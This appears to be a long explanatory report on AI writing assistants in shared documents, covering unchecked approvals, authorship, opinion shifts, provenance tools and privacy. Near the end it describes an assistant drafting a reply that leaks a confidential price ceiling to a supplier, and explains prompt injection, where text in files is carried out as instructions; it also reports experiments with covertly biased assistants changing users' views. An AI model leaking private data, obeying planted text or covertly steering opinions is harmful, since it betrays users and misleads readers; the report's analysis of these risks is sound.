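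Ben opens the document and sees that Sofia requested the change. He assumes she has read the result and left it for him to approve. The new sentence is clear and grammatical, so he clicks "Approve", and the comment closes. When Sofia returns, she finds the new text in place and assumes Ben compared it with the original before approving it.

Both authors have now seen the sentence, and each believes the other has checked it. The report claims an improvement in all five clinics.

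Lehmann and colleagues didn't report a case like this and had no way to detect one. But their editor allowed it, and users accepted 48 suggestions that someone else had requested. Word allows it too, because anyone with edit rights can accept a tracked change that a colleague requested from Copilot.

Gemini's private previews in Google Docs avoid part of the problem, since only Sofia could accept the change. But they also remove Ben's chance to catch the mistake before it enters the text. If he later sees the shorter sentence, he may assume that Sofia wrote it herself. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) raises the related concern that shared evaluation can become a bottleneck when members of a research team work with AI in separate, private sessions.

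In their answers about sharing AI-supported work, 87 Microsoft employees wanted someone to check the output but didn't say who should do it or how thoroughly. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 employees and surveyed another 1,534 about working with people and AI.

If the sender doesn't check AI-generated work, the job of checking it passes to the recipient. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey of US desk workers in which 38% said they had received "workslop", poor AI-generated work that a colleague had passed on. These workers estimated they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it.

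A record of who clicked "Approve" would help Sofia and Ben find out what happened, but it wouldn't show whether Ben had compared the two sentences. Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nobody Did This* that a person can prompt an AI, review its text and accept it without being able to defend what it says. Their workshop proposal doesn't measure how often this happens, but the argument fits the experiments on individuals, in which many people accepted flawed suggestions for vague reasons.

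Co-authors may also want to know why a sentence changed. In *Why "why"?* (2023), 40 people worked in pairs to write two essays, giving reasons for their edits in only one. Their survey answers didn't differ significantly between the two essays, but most of the people interviewed afterwards preferred a partner who gave reasons. Ben might struggle to give a reason, because he didn't ask for the edit and the agent chose the words.

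A team can reduce the confusion by agreeing on two rules. The person who requests a suggestion compares it with the original before leaving it for others, and the person who knows the passage best approves any change to its meaning. The approver can add a short note on what they checked, such as "matches the clinic figures". Ben would then have had to check the figures or admit that he hadn't. Nobody seems to have tested these rules in a team, and they would be excessive for spelling corrections.

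## Does the text still say what its authors mean?

Suppose Nadia asks the assistant to draft a paragraph recommending a new supplier, changes two words and puts it in her team's report. She may feel that the paragraph isn't really hers but still sign the report without mentioning the assistant. She may also become a little surer about the supplier.

Researchers have studied all three effects, which don't always occur together. People put their names on text they don't feel they own, and they approve text that makes them sound more extreme than their own writing does. Nearly all the evidence comes from studies of people writing alone.

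### Do writers feel the text is theirs?

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is one's own, regardless of who legally owns it or is named as its author. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) measured this feeling in 30 people who each produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves. For the other three, they edited up to 30 words of a GPT-3 draft, chose one of three drafts, or took the only draft offered. They then rated who each text should belong to on a scale from "me" to "AI".

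People felt much less ownership of all three AI postcards than of the one they wrote themselves. Editing a draft made them feel more in control than simply receiving one, but it didn't significantly increase their sense of ownership. The study was small, so it may have missed a modest difference.

The way the text arrives may matter more. In *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (Lehmann, Markert and colleagues, 2022), 18 people wrote short texts on their phones with and without GPT-2, an early language model. One version of the app offered three phrases to choose from. Another kept adding words, about one per second, until the user stopped it. Participants rated how much they felt like the author on a five-point scale, and the median was 5 without AI, 4 with the list and 3 with the continuous text.

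The continuous version is closer to a draft that streams into the document, as drafts from Google's "Help me create" did in 2025, than to ordinary autocomplete, which shows suggested words in grey until the writer accepts them.

People also did by far the most correcting in the version where they felt least like authors. They pressed backspace an average of 188 times per text, compared with 40 with the list and 46 without AI. Much of this correcting was cleanup, because GPT-2 often wrote things they didn't want to say. A better model might leave people feeling more like authors, or it might give them less reason to edit the text.

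Newer models seem to produce text that people are glad to use. In the main experiment of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults each wrote paragraphs on three political issues. For each issue, they also got a version by Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which they were asked to edit until it reflected their opinion. They preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. This doesn't contradict the postcard results, because people can prefer a text without feeling that they wrote it.

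### Would they name the AI as a contributor?

In the postcard experiment, participants could write whatever they liked in the author field when they posted each card online. Only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI on any of the AI postcards. Most put their own name under text they had said should belong to the AI, which Draxler and colleagues call the AI ghostwriter effect. Seventeen thought labelling AI text shouldn't be compulsory. One saw the AI as only a tool for expressing the writer's own message.

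In a second experiment, 96 people received a finished postcard and picked its authors from a list that included "AI" and "GPT-3". Of these, 71 (74%) named the AI, compared with seven of the 30 people (23%) who received a finished postcard in the first experiment. The list probably explains much of the increase, but the same 96 people also received a postcard supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, which may have made them think about credit. Seventy-nine of them credited Sasha.

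Both experiments date from 2022, before the journal Nature and the preprint site arXiv published policies on AI-generated text. Those policies discourage or forbid naming a tool as an author and recommend describing its use in the methods section. So a researcher who leaves the AI out of the byline today may be following the rules, as long as she mentions it elsewhere. The postcards can't be used to estimate how often people at work fail to mention the AI at all.

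### Can suggestions change what people believe?

AI writing assistants can affect their users' views, at least when the assistant consistently argues for one side. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people in the US wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue their text, with a hidden instruction to argue that social media is either good or bad.

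People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue the assistant's side in their posts. The average opinion in the posts moved by half a standard deviation. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Survey answers moved by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, which is usually considered a small effect.

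Laziness explains only part of this shift. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without taking anything from the assistant and took only 11.5% entirely from it. The assistant still influenced what people wrote when they spent four to six minutes on their five sentences, with an effect of 0.34. Only 10% of participants who agreed with the assistant's slant said its suggestions were unbalanced, and only 30% of those who disagreed with it did.

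A weakness of the experiment was that Jakesch and colleagues asked people about their original opinion only after the task. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments with 2,582 people in which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, dealt with this problem.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose AI assistant suggested text in favour of testing ended up more supportive of it than people who wrote alone, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing and shifted less, so new information can't fully explain the shift. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words.

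In the second, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks in advance. The topics included the death penalty and fracking, on which many people presumably already had views. People with a biased assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards the assistant's side, while the control group didn't move.

The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so how long the shift lasts is unknown.

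In all three experiments the researchers biased the assistant on purpose, so the results don't show how much Gemini or Copilot changes people's minds in ordinary use. A team could create a similar bias by accident if one colleague sets up a shared agent to argue for a new supplier and others use it without reading its instructions. Jakesch's model also tended to follow the writer when she argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers had to repeat their instruction before her latest sentence. Without such an instruction, an assistant may be more likely to reinforce a writer's opinion than to change it.

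### Ordinary assistants make writers sound surer

Röttger and colleagues didn't tell their models which side to take. Each model worked from what the writer supplied, which was a rating of how much she agreed with a proposal, a few bullet points or a full paragraph. More than 10,000 readers then rated the human and AI-assisted versions without knowing that AI was involved. The researchers left out cases where writers preferred their own version, since those writers would presumably not have used the AI's.

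The table shows some of the changes, on scales from 0 to 100, and how acceptable writers rated each kind of change, where 100 is fully acceptable.

| How the AI-assisted version seemed to readers | Average change | Acceptability to writers |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in its political stance | +4.5 | 35.0 |

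Writers also seemed more confident (+7.8), more optimistic (+9.6) and a little less angry (−3.7). A reader of Nadia's paragraph might think she is surer about the supplier than she is, and a colleague's complaint might sound more cheerful than he intended.

These impressions can affect what readers do. In a follow-up, 802 readers each had 20p to share with a paragraph's author, knowing that the author would receive three times whatever they gave and could send some back. They gave about 1.6p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. Almost 8,000 other readers rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs shifted their ratings 1.4 points more on a 100-point scale than human ones did. Where the AI had changed readers' impression of the writer only slightly, AI-assisted paragraphs were no more persuasive than human ones.

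The effects on readers are modest, and the paragraphs were all about politics. But these findings are the best evidence on what happens when people read a text whose author approved an AI's wording.

### Is a writer who revises suggestions still the author?

Many people would say that AI suggestions don't threaten authorship, because writers have always borrowed phrases, followed templates and taken advice from editors. On this view, a person who reads the suggestions, picks some, changes others and signs the result is the author, just as a minister is the author of a speech an aide drafted.

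Some of the evidence supports this. Jakesch's participants accepted more suggestions when they agreed with the assistant, so they were exercising judgement. Röttger's participants could have used the paragraphs they had already written, but they usually thought the AI's were better.

But this argument depends on the writer's opinion staying the same while she checks each suggestion against it. In Williams-Ceci's experiments, people's opinions changed even when they turned down every suggestion. A writer can therefore approve a sentence because it matches an opinion that the suggestions helped form.

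People also revised less than they would need to for the argument to hold. Röttger and colleagues told people to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but people changed it only 23% of the time. The median edited paragraph stayed about 96% the same. In a second study, with 669 new writers, some had to acknowledge a warning, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The writers who were warned edited no more than the others and were just as likely to prefer the AI version. People writing under their own names at work might take more care.

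These changes may not be distortions, because the researchers used the writer's own paragraph as the standard. Someone with a firm opinion may write about it hesitantly, so a more forceful paragraph could be closer to what they think. Many of the writers apparently thought so. But they also said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme, and on average it did.

The writer who revises the text is still its author in the sense that matters most in an office, because she is responsible for it. But the text may not say what she would have said without the assistant, and she may be unable to tell when it doesn't.

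Readers' impressions changed less when the model had more of the writer's own text to work with. Averaged over 20 qualities, they changed by about 10 points when it had only a rating or bullet points, by 6.0 when it had the writer's full paragraph and an instruction to "improve" it, and by 4.8 when the instruction was to "rewrite" it. Nadia would probably do better to write a rough paragraph first than to ask for one from notes.

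A 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position did less, reducing the extra extremity from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then had software generate several versions and choose the one it predicted would be closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the extra extremity to 3.4 points, but writers preferred the AI version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. The chosen versions also sounded less clear and confident, qualities people had liked. Readers tend to see clear, confident paragraphs as more extreme, so it may be hard to keep the clarity and confidence without the extra extremity.

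### Do people start to sound alike?

An assistant can enrich each text while making a set of texts more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 people in India and 58 in the US write four short texts in English. Participants wrote about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. About half of them got autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

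Indian and American texts on the same topic were more similar when written with AI, averaging 0.54 compared with 0.48 without it on a scale where 1 means the same content (an effect size of 0.44). AI moved the Indian texts toward what Americans wrote unaided (an effect of 0.22) more than it moved the American texts toward what Indians wrote unaided (0.12).

The assistant always suggested pizza or sushi first for food and Christmas first for festivals, but Indian participants often ignored these suggestions. Its subtler changes to the text are more relevant to office work. Texts about Diwali written without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while those written with AI had more about family gatherings and joy.

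In the requests for leave, which didn't mention festivals or food that could reveal the writer's nationality, a simple classifier distinguished Indian from American writers with 83% accuracy without AI and 60% with it. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time in the AI group. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain why the two groups' writing became more alike, since AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both. The Indian participants' vocabulary became more varied with AI, until it matched the Americans'.

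The study was small and used an assistant from 2024, but later work with other models found similar effects. Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted paragraphs gave readers more uniform impressions on 22 of 29 qualities. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares AI edits of essays with the edits people made themselves. The AI edits were larger and moved essays in the same direction whichever model made them, while people's edits varied in direction.

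The same paper reports that extensive AI use shifted essays from taking a side towards neutrality. That seems to conflict with Röttger's finding that AI makes writers look more extreme. The difference may be that Röttger's models were given the writer's opinion and had to express it, whereas a person who leaves more of the thinking to a model may get a balanced answer to a question she would have taken sides on. In both cases, the text can differ from what its author thinks.

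### What if a tool gives several authors one voice?

Google's "Match writing style", described earlier, is a tool of this kind. Readers usually want a report to sound as if one person wrote it, and human editors have long done this job. But tone often shows how sure each contributor is, and matching the style can hide that.

Suppose three people write a report on the new supplier:

- An engineer writes, "We saw no failures in 200 hours of testing, but we haven't tested below freezing."
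- Someone in finance writes, "This would probably save about €40,000, depending on the exchange rate."
- A sales manager writes, "Customers will love it."

A tool might turn this into "Testing showed that the part is reliable. It will save €40,000, and customers will welcome the change." The style is now consistent, and all three claims sound equally certain. The edit has changed the meaning most for the two people who knew the limits of their evidence.

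There doesn't seem to be a published test of whether "Match writing style" makes this kind of change. In Röttger's study of single writers, those whose own paragraphs seemed least confident gained about 18 points in apparent confidence with AI, while those whose paragraphs seemed most confident gained fewer than three. Part of that gap may be chance, because writers whose paragraphs happened to get unusually low ratings would tend to score higher on a second version even without AI. If the pattern holds in teams, a tool that evens out tone would do so mostly by making cautious contributors sound bolder.

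Very little is known about the other effects in groups. The study of Japanese and native English speakers described earlier had two authors per text, but it didn't measure whether anyone's opinion changed. The week-long study of teams had no comparison group that worked without AI.

A team might resist a slanted assistant better than one person would. People whose views the assistant opposed were more likely to notice its bias, so a team whose members disagree is more likely to include someone who objects. A team whose members agree may not notice the bias. A team could also do worse than a single writer if everyone uses the same assistant, because several colleagues may make the same point in similar words and mistake this for independent agreement. No experiment appears to have tested either possibility.

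People in a group could also feel less ownership of the text. If Nadia doesn't feel that the supplier paragraph is hers, and her colleagues assume it is, nobody may be ready to defend it when a customer asks where the €40,000 came from. With a tool that evens out style, the simplest precaution is for each contributor to check their own claims for a lost "probably" or a missing condition, because the person who accepted the edits may not know which of those words mattered.

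## What should co-authors see of each other's AI use?

When AI text enters a shared document, co-authors should probably be able to see the prompt behind it and the passage it replaced, but they don't need to watch a colleague type the prompt. In a small experiment, people who tried both arrangements preferred this one, which fits older research on writers' dislike of being watched. Google and Microsoft don't describe any such feature for Docs or Word.

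### When, where and how

An editor can show co-authors three things about a colleague's use of an assistant:

- when the colleague is using it, for example through a notice that somebody is writing a prompt
- where its text stands in the document
- how that text came about, meaning the prompt and the original passage

Co-authors who can see when somebody is prompting the assistant know why that person has gone quiet and that a paragraph may be about to change. If they know where the AI text is, they can check it more closely. Seeing the prompt and the original passage lets them judge whether the assistant did what their colleague asked, and whether it did anything else.

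Nikhita Joshi and Yen-Ting Yeh set out these three questions in *Show Me Your Prompts!*, published in September 2026. They point out that Google Docs and Overleaf, an editor popular with scientists, show co-authors none of this information. New text just appears, as if someone had pasted it in.

### Eight pairs tried four levels of sharing

Joshi and Yeh recruited 16 people, in pairs who already knew each other. In the researchers' editor, a writer selected a passage, typed a prompt in a comment beside it and decided whether to accept the answer from GPT-5.4 Mini. The editor had four versions, which differed only in what the partner could see.

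Every pair used all four, in varying order. Each time, they brainstormed for five minutes about a statement, such as the claim that learning about the past has no value today. One person then wrote a paragraph for about four minutes while the other watched, and then they swapped roles. Writers had to accept at least three AI answers each time.

| What the partner saw | What it revealed | Overall rank | Ranked it first or second | Partner could follow the writer's thinking (median, 1–7) |
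|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 4 | 0 of 16 | 2 |
| A comment reading "Generated by AI", after acceptance | Where | 3 | 6 of 16 | 3 |
| The prompt and the original passage, after acceptance | Where and how | 1 | 16 of 16 | 6 |
| Everything live, including the prompt as the writer typed it | When, where and how | 2 | 10 of 16 | 7 |

Every participant ranked the version that shared nothing third or fourth. One complained that they had to reread the whole text after each change to understand what their partner was doing. Five people wanted to check the AI's text for mistakes, and five thought they could learn from their partner's prompts. One of them saw a partner ask for a more persuasive paragraph and tried the same request in the next round.

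The plain "Generated by AI" comment did little better than sharing nothing. One participant said it increased distrust because it gave no useful information about the text. A company that wants to look transparent may well start with this kind of label, since it is the simplest to add.

Live sharing gave partners the most information but came second overall. Half the participants said they felt some discomfort about sharing their prompting, especially when their partner could see it live. Six worried about what their partner would think of their prompts, though only one admitted to judging a partner's. Three found the live updates annoying or distracting, and another said a partner's prompt had "hijacked my own thought process".

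### Why didn't writers feel less comfortable?

Joshi and Yeh found no meaningful difference on the questionnaire in writers' comfort between the four versions, although earlier research had suggested there would be one. In *Why Users Do Not Want to Write Together* (2017), Wang, Tan and Lu interviewed 30 people from universities and industry, who were reluctant to commit fully to editing the same text at the same time. Yeh, Joshi and a colleague later found that writers felt more comfortable when the editor delayed and hid more of their typing, but their collaborators then knew less about what they were doing.

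Joshi and Yeh suggest that people may mind less about sharing prompts because the resulting text doesn't feel like their own. The experiment's design may also have hidden a difference, since partners were watching the document in all four versions, even the most private one, and 15 of the 16 participants had said beforehand that they were comfortable writing with others. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on comfort, and there may have been one, judging by the written answers.

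The preference for sharing is more convincing. If participants had ranked the versions at random, all 16 would have put the "nothing" version in the bottom half only about once in 65,000 tries. This estimate assumes that partners didn't influence each other and ignores ties, which the researchers allowed. The preference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not apply to other kinds of people and workplaces.

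Five participants said they might be less comfortable sharing prompts where one person had power over the other, such as with a supervisor. A manager may remember a clumsy prompt at the next appraisal. In the experiment, each person who revealed prompts also got to see their partner's, but a manager who rarely writes in the document would see the staff's prompts and reveal almost none.

The pairs also worked at the same time, in a session of about 100 minutes. Colleagues more often open a document hours apart, when nobody else is there to see a prompt being typed, though others may read a stored prompt for months afterward. Finding out how people feel about that would take a longer study with real managers and their staff.

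### What do Google Docs and Word record?

A text's provenance is the record of where it came from and how it changed. In Google Docs, the version history lists the people who edited the document and shows each person's changes in a different colour, according to Pawa IT's *Tips to edit & collaborate on files*, a reseller's guide. Only the owner and people with edit rights can open it, so a reviewer with only comment rights can't look up who changed a sentence.

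The guide doesn't mention an assistant. Since the history lists people, an accepted Gemini edit probably appears under the name of whoever accepted it. Google also doesn't describe any label for the comments and replies that Gemini drafts in the user's own "tone and style", so a colleague may not be able to tell that Gemini wrote them.

The prompt is saved, but only the person who wrote it can see it. In February, Google (2026) announced that conversations in Gemini's side panel would carry over between sessions and "remain private". A co-author who wants to know what someone asked the assistant to do still has to ask that person.

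Microsoft doesn't say whether Copilot's tracked changes in Word carry Copilot's name, the user's or both, although Hendrich promised edits that are "transparent, auditable, and granular". A team can find out by turning on tracking, asking Copilot to change a word and looking at the name on the change. Colleagues can't tell that the assistant wrote the words if only the user's name appears, and they don't know whom to ask about them if only Copilot's does.

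In Microsoft's Copilot Pages, co-authors can hover over the profile picture beside a paragraph to see which text came from Copilot, marked with its name and icon, and who prompted it. They can click the picture to see the date and time of the edit. When several people have edited a paragraph, they can also see which parts each person wrote. Microsoft doesn't describe any way to see the prompt.

### What does a provenance tool add?

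Grammarly Authorship, which works inside Docs and Word, keeps a more detailed record. According to Grammarly's *About Authorship*, the tool distinguishes typed text from text pasted from a website or a chatbot, and it stores deleted text and the writer's prompts to AI tools. It is off by default in both editors. The writer decides whether to share the report and can leave out the replay, which shows the document being written step by step.

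Grammarly's tool works better for a student who wants to prove she wrote an essay than for a team. It stores its data on one device, so if the writer switches to another, the earlier text becomes "Unknown". In a report by three people, each person's record would presumably have large gaps where the others had written. In Word, the history may also become unreliable after 20 pages.

Grammarly Authorship also has trouble identifying text from assistants built into editors. Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025) reports that Authorship marked a document generated by Gemini inside Google Docs as "Unknown" because nobody had typed or pasted the text. Grammarly was working on a fix in December 2025.

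Some newer tools avoid such gaps by moving the writing into their own editor. *Humanly* (2026) describes a platform that records typing and AI help in one workspace and packages a finished session as a sealed certificate. The platform is meant for uses such as coursework and peer review, where an outsider wants evidence of how someone worked. Co-authors, who already trust each other to some extent, more often need to know what happened to a particular sentence.

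### One sentence, three people and an assistant

Grace writes in a company report, "In our two test depots, deliveries were about 12% faster in spring." Omar asks the assistant to shorten the sentence for the summary and accepts its version, "Deliveries were 12% faster in spring." A week later, Ines gets corrected data and changes the figure, so the sentence now reads, "Deliveries were 15% faster in spring."

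The assistant only removed words from this sentence, but its deletions changed the meaning more than any other edit did, because readers will now think the result covers the whole company. Labelling the sentence "human" would still be accurate in one sense, since Grace typed most of the surviving words and Ines typed the new figure. The label would miss the assistant's part because it can't mark words that are no longer there.

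With an "AI" label, a colleague who doubts the 15% might blame the assistant or go to Omar, even though Ines has the data.

A more precise measure of AI use doesn't necessarily help. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) suggests that editors could display a live "AI % of draft" figure and lasting marks on passages that came from AI. If the figure counted surviving words, it would be 0% for the sentence that lost Grace's two depots. The paper also proposes a revision history that separates human edits from accepted AI text, which would be more useful here because Grace could find the step at which the depots disappeared.

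*Who Asked for This?* (2026) proposes software that would record each user's request, the passage it concerned and the text before and after the edit, then trace individual words through later revisions. Grace could see that Omar had asked for a shorter sentence, that the assistant had removed the mention of the depots to shorten it, and that Ines had changed only the number.

The team probably couldn't reconstruct all this from memory. The same paper cites research in which people later misremembered whether ideas and text were their own or the AI's. Their memory was worst when they had worked on the text together with the AI.

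Grammarly has already had to change its Authorship labels because some text combines human and AI writing. Until late 2025, Authorship marked anything that had passed through Grammarly's "Humanize" tool as "Typed by a Human", even if a chatbot had written the original. Plagiarism Today found that such text now appears as "AI-Generated or Rephrased with AI". This closes the loophole, but the new label covers both a paragraph that AI wrote from scratch and one that a person wrote and AI reworded.

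### The case for drafting in private

Writers had good reasons to want privacy long before AI assistants. For *Upwelling*, the research lab Ink & Switch interviewed professional writers and editors about shared documents. Some felt as if they were working in a fishbowl, and some were troubled that senior colleagues or management might be monitoring them. One journalist said, "Writers don't want first drafts visible to the editor."

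To hide their editing, some of these writers asked collaborators to close the document while they worked, and others switched their device to airplane mode. Some copied the whole text into a separate file, edited it there and pasted it back.

People could avoid shared prompts just as easily. If an editor showed co-authors every prompt live, a nervous employee could use a chatbot in another window and paste in the answer. Co-authors would then know less than if the editor had shared only accepted changes. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens, but the interviews make it plausible.

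A prompt can also expose more than a rough draft does. Someone might ask an assistant to explain a term that everyone else on the team seems to know, or to make a complaint sound less angry. Four of Joshi and Yeh's participants said sharing prompts had changed how they behaved, in some cases leading them to write better prompts. Other users might stop asking questions they find embarrassing.

When two co-authors draft privately, they can make conflicting changes without knowing it. One might replace a term throughout the report while the other writes a new section using the old term. The software merges both changes without a warning, so someone has to notice the inconsistency.

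Ink & Switch tried to reduce this risk in Upwelling, its experimental editor. Writers work in drafts they can keep private or share before merging them into the document. Each draft has a title, such as "Reworking the introduction", so colleagues who can see it know which section to leave alone. Upwelling tracks every edit, so reviewers can examine the changes even if the writer worked alone.

This arrangement is close to the one that came out best in the prompt-sharing experiment. In both, the writer can experiment without colleagues watching, and colleagues can see what changed once the work is ready. Joshi and Yeh recommend adding a live notice such as "Bob is writing a prompt..." to alert colleagues without revealing the prompt's wording. For sensitive requests, a short description of the purpose might be a fair substitute for the exact prompt, though their experiment didn't test this.

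If co-authors see the details only after acceptance, Grace learns too late to stop her two depots from being deleted. Joshi and Yeh suggest that editors could share the details before acceptance so that everyone can decide, as Lehmann's team did with agents that answered in shared comments. Sharing them earlier would suit a contract clause better than a first draft.

### Should colleagues have to say they used AI?

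An editor's record can't replace what colleagues tell each other. When Choudhuri and colleagues asked Microsoft employees what they considered good and bad practice in AI-supported work, 630 of the roughly 990 who answered (63.6%) said the sender should read and verify the work before sending it. Only 118 (11.9%) said the sender should disclose whether and how much AI was used. Another 50 (5.0%) rejected special disclosure or thought not using AI was the greater failing.

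The question was open-ended, so people who didn't mention disclosure may still want it. But the answers suggest that colleagues care more about whether someone has checked the work than about which tool produced it. A smaller group of 48 wanted the sender to explain what had been checked and what remained uncertain. Fourteen objected to labels that only ask the recipient to verify AI text.

Disclosing AI use can also make people think less of the person who discloses it. Choudhuri and colleagues cite studies in which people trusted someone less, or thought them less competent, after learning that the person had used AI. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) notes that few writers volunteer that they used AI, partly because they fear it will make their work seem less original or credible.

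Yet four participants in the prompt-sharing experiment said that openness improved trust. One likely reason for the difference is that everyone in that experiment had to use AI, so admitting it couldn't make anyone look lazy. A team might get some of this benefit by agreeing at the start that everyone may use an assistant and will say when they do.

A general statement that "we used AI" is of little use inside a team because it doesn't identify who used it. Such a statement might be easier to make, since no single author has to take the blame, but *AI and the research assistant* (2026) found little support for a version of this idea in economics working papers. Papers by a single author disclosed AI use more often than papers by teams of any size, though the study's main tests rest on very few cases.

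*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) observes that disclosures rarely explain how the writer used AI, which parts it changed, or how anyone reviewed the result. It proposes recording these details for each section or paragraph, which is probably too much for an ordinary report. Omar could cover the essentials in one comment: "I shortened this with Gemini and removed the reference to the two depots. Grace, is that all right?"

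## What private or untrusted material can pass through the assistant?

An assistant can reveal private information in a shared document, because the person who prompts it can often read emails and files that the document's other readers can't. It can also follow instructions that a collaborator or an outsider has put in the text, because a language model can't reliably distinguish the text it is working on from the request it should carry out. Microsoft and Google have safeguards against both risks, but many depend on one person noticing the problem before approving an edit or a reply.

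### Whose permissions count?

Gemini can read the same files as the person using it, according to Google's *What controls Gemini’s access to Workspace data*. This stops employees from using Gemini to read files they can't open themselves. But once Gemini's answer is in a shared document, everyone with access to that document can read it, including people who can't open the file it came from.

When an assistant adds a figure to a shared document, the user may not know which file it came from. Someone who copies a figure into the wrong document by hand can also leak it, but they have opened the file and probably seen the word "confidential" at the top. In *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026), Google presents the assistant's ability to find material itself as a convenience, promising that users will no longer have to supply the background for every request.

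### A reply to an outside partner

Maya buys packaging for a food company. She is writing a supply plan in a shared document with Pavel, who works for one of the suppliers. Her company's finance team keeps a spreadsheet with the price the company expects to pay, 18 cents a box, and the most it would pay, 21 cents. Maya can open the spreadsheet, but Pavel can't.

Pavel, a supplier, asks in a comment which price the plan should use. Maya tells the assistant to answer him from the latest forecast, and it drafts this reply: "Please use 18 cents a box. We have room up to 21 cents if costs rise." Maya thinks the reply looks helpful and posts it. The first sentence answers Pavel's question, but from the second he can see how far he can raise his price.

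Nobody has broken an access rule, because Maya is allowed to read the spreadsheet and Pavel is allowed to read the comment. She can delete the reply, but he may already have seen it or received it by email. If the figure had gone into the plan itself and Pavel had edit rights, he could still find it in the version history after she removed it.

A link to the file would have been safer than a figure copied out of it, because readers would normally still need permission to open the file.

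The same thing can happen within one company. In a sample prompt from Hendrich, the user asks Copilot to add comments where finance or legal staff need to approve something, "based on what came up in last week's review meeting". Some of the document's readers may not have been invited to that meeting.

### Microsoft requires a preview

Before Copilot edits a shared document using Work IQ (its link to the user's files, emails and meetings), it shows the user a preview and needs their approval. The user can still approve a disclosure without noticing it, so Microsoft overstates the protection when it says this "prevents accidental sharing of sensitive or unintended content with collaborators".

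Microsoft's *Welcome to Copilot in Word* states a broader rule, that Copilot previews its changes to any shared document, whether or not it has used Work IQ. If that is right, Copilot no longer edits shared documents before anyone has seen the changes, and the warnings about direct edits now apply mainly to documents with a single author.

The broader version is probably newer, because it says Copilot opens with editing already on, while the other support page tells users to switch it on. Users are safer relying only on the narrower promise until Microsoft reconciles the two pages.

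Copilot can now write replies in comment threads, but neither version mentions them, so it is unclear whether Word would have shown Maya a preview of her reply to Pavel.

### What does Google do in the same case?

Gemini's suggested edits are private until the requester approves them, whatever sources they draw on, so Google doesn't need a special preview for private sources. Google also has users post drafted replies themselves, so Maya could have read hers first.

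By default, Gemini doesn't search an organisation's Drive and Gmail if someone outside the organisation created the open document or can open it, which includes documents open to anyone with the link. Gemini can then use only the open document, unless the user changes the search settings. Google describes this restriction in an answer it added to its privacy page for business customers on 6 October 2026.

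With that default, Gemini would not have found the finance team's spreadsheet. This protects Maya better than a preview does, because an assistant can't reveal a figure it hasn't read. Google doesn't say whether a user can add a single private file by hand without changing the settings.

Gemini's side panel also shows a banner on these documents warning that outsiders may be able to see prompts and AI-generated content. The warning about prompts seems to contradict Google's statement on the same page that collaborators can't see a user's prompts, even in shared files. The banner may just be a precaution, but it gives users a reason to keep confidential details out of prompts when working with outsiders.

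The restriction depends on who can open the document when Gemini is used. A team might write a plan internally, with Gemini searching everyone's files, and share it with a supplier a month later. Any private figures Gemini added would already be in the text, and Google doesn't describe any check when a document is shared.

Google also doesn't describe a similar restriction for colleagues with narrower access. A department head might use Gemini to revise a reorganisation plan that 40 employees can read, while her inbox contains emails about redundancies. According to Google's help page on sources, a new conversation starts with Drive, Gmail, Chat and Calendar search turned on. Reading each suggestion herself may be her only way to keep the contents of those emails out of the plan.

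"Help me create" may be an exception to Google's private previews, because it used to stream drafts straight into the document. At that time, according to Google, it could read only the files a user had named, but the version announced in April (Google, 2026) also draws on emails and chats. If it still streams drafts into the document, colleagues could see private material before the requester has read it. A new document often has no other readers yet, but one created in a shared folder may already have some.

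### Text that acts as an instruction

The model receives the user's request, the document, its comments and any source files all as text. If a sentence in one of the files reads like a request, the model may carry it out, even though the user didn't write it and may never have seen it.

As Google explains, an attacker can share malicious content with someone who then unknowingly refers to it in a prompt. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it doesn't require access to the victim's assistant.

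It could also happen by accident. A co-author might leave a colleague a note in the text saying "make this section more positive". An assistant asked to correct the spelling might then make the section more positive as well.

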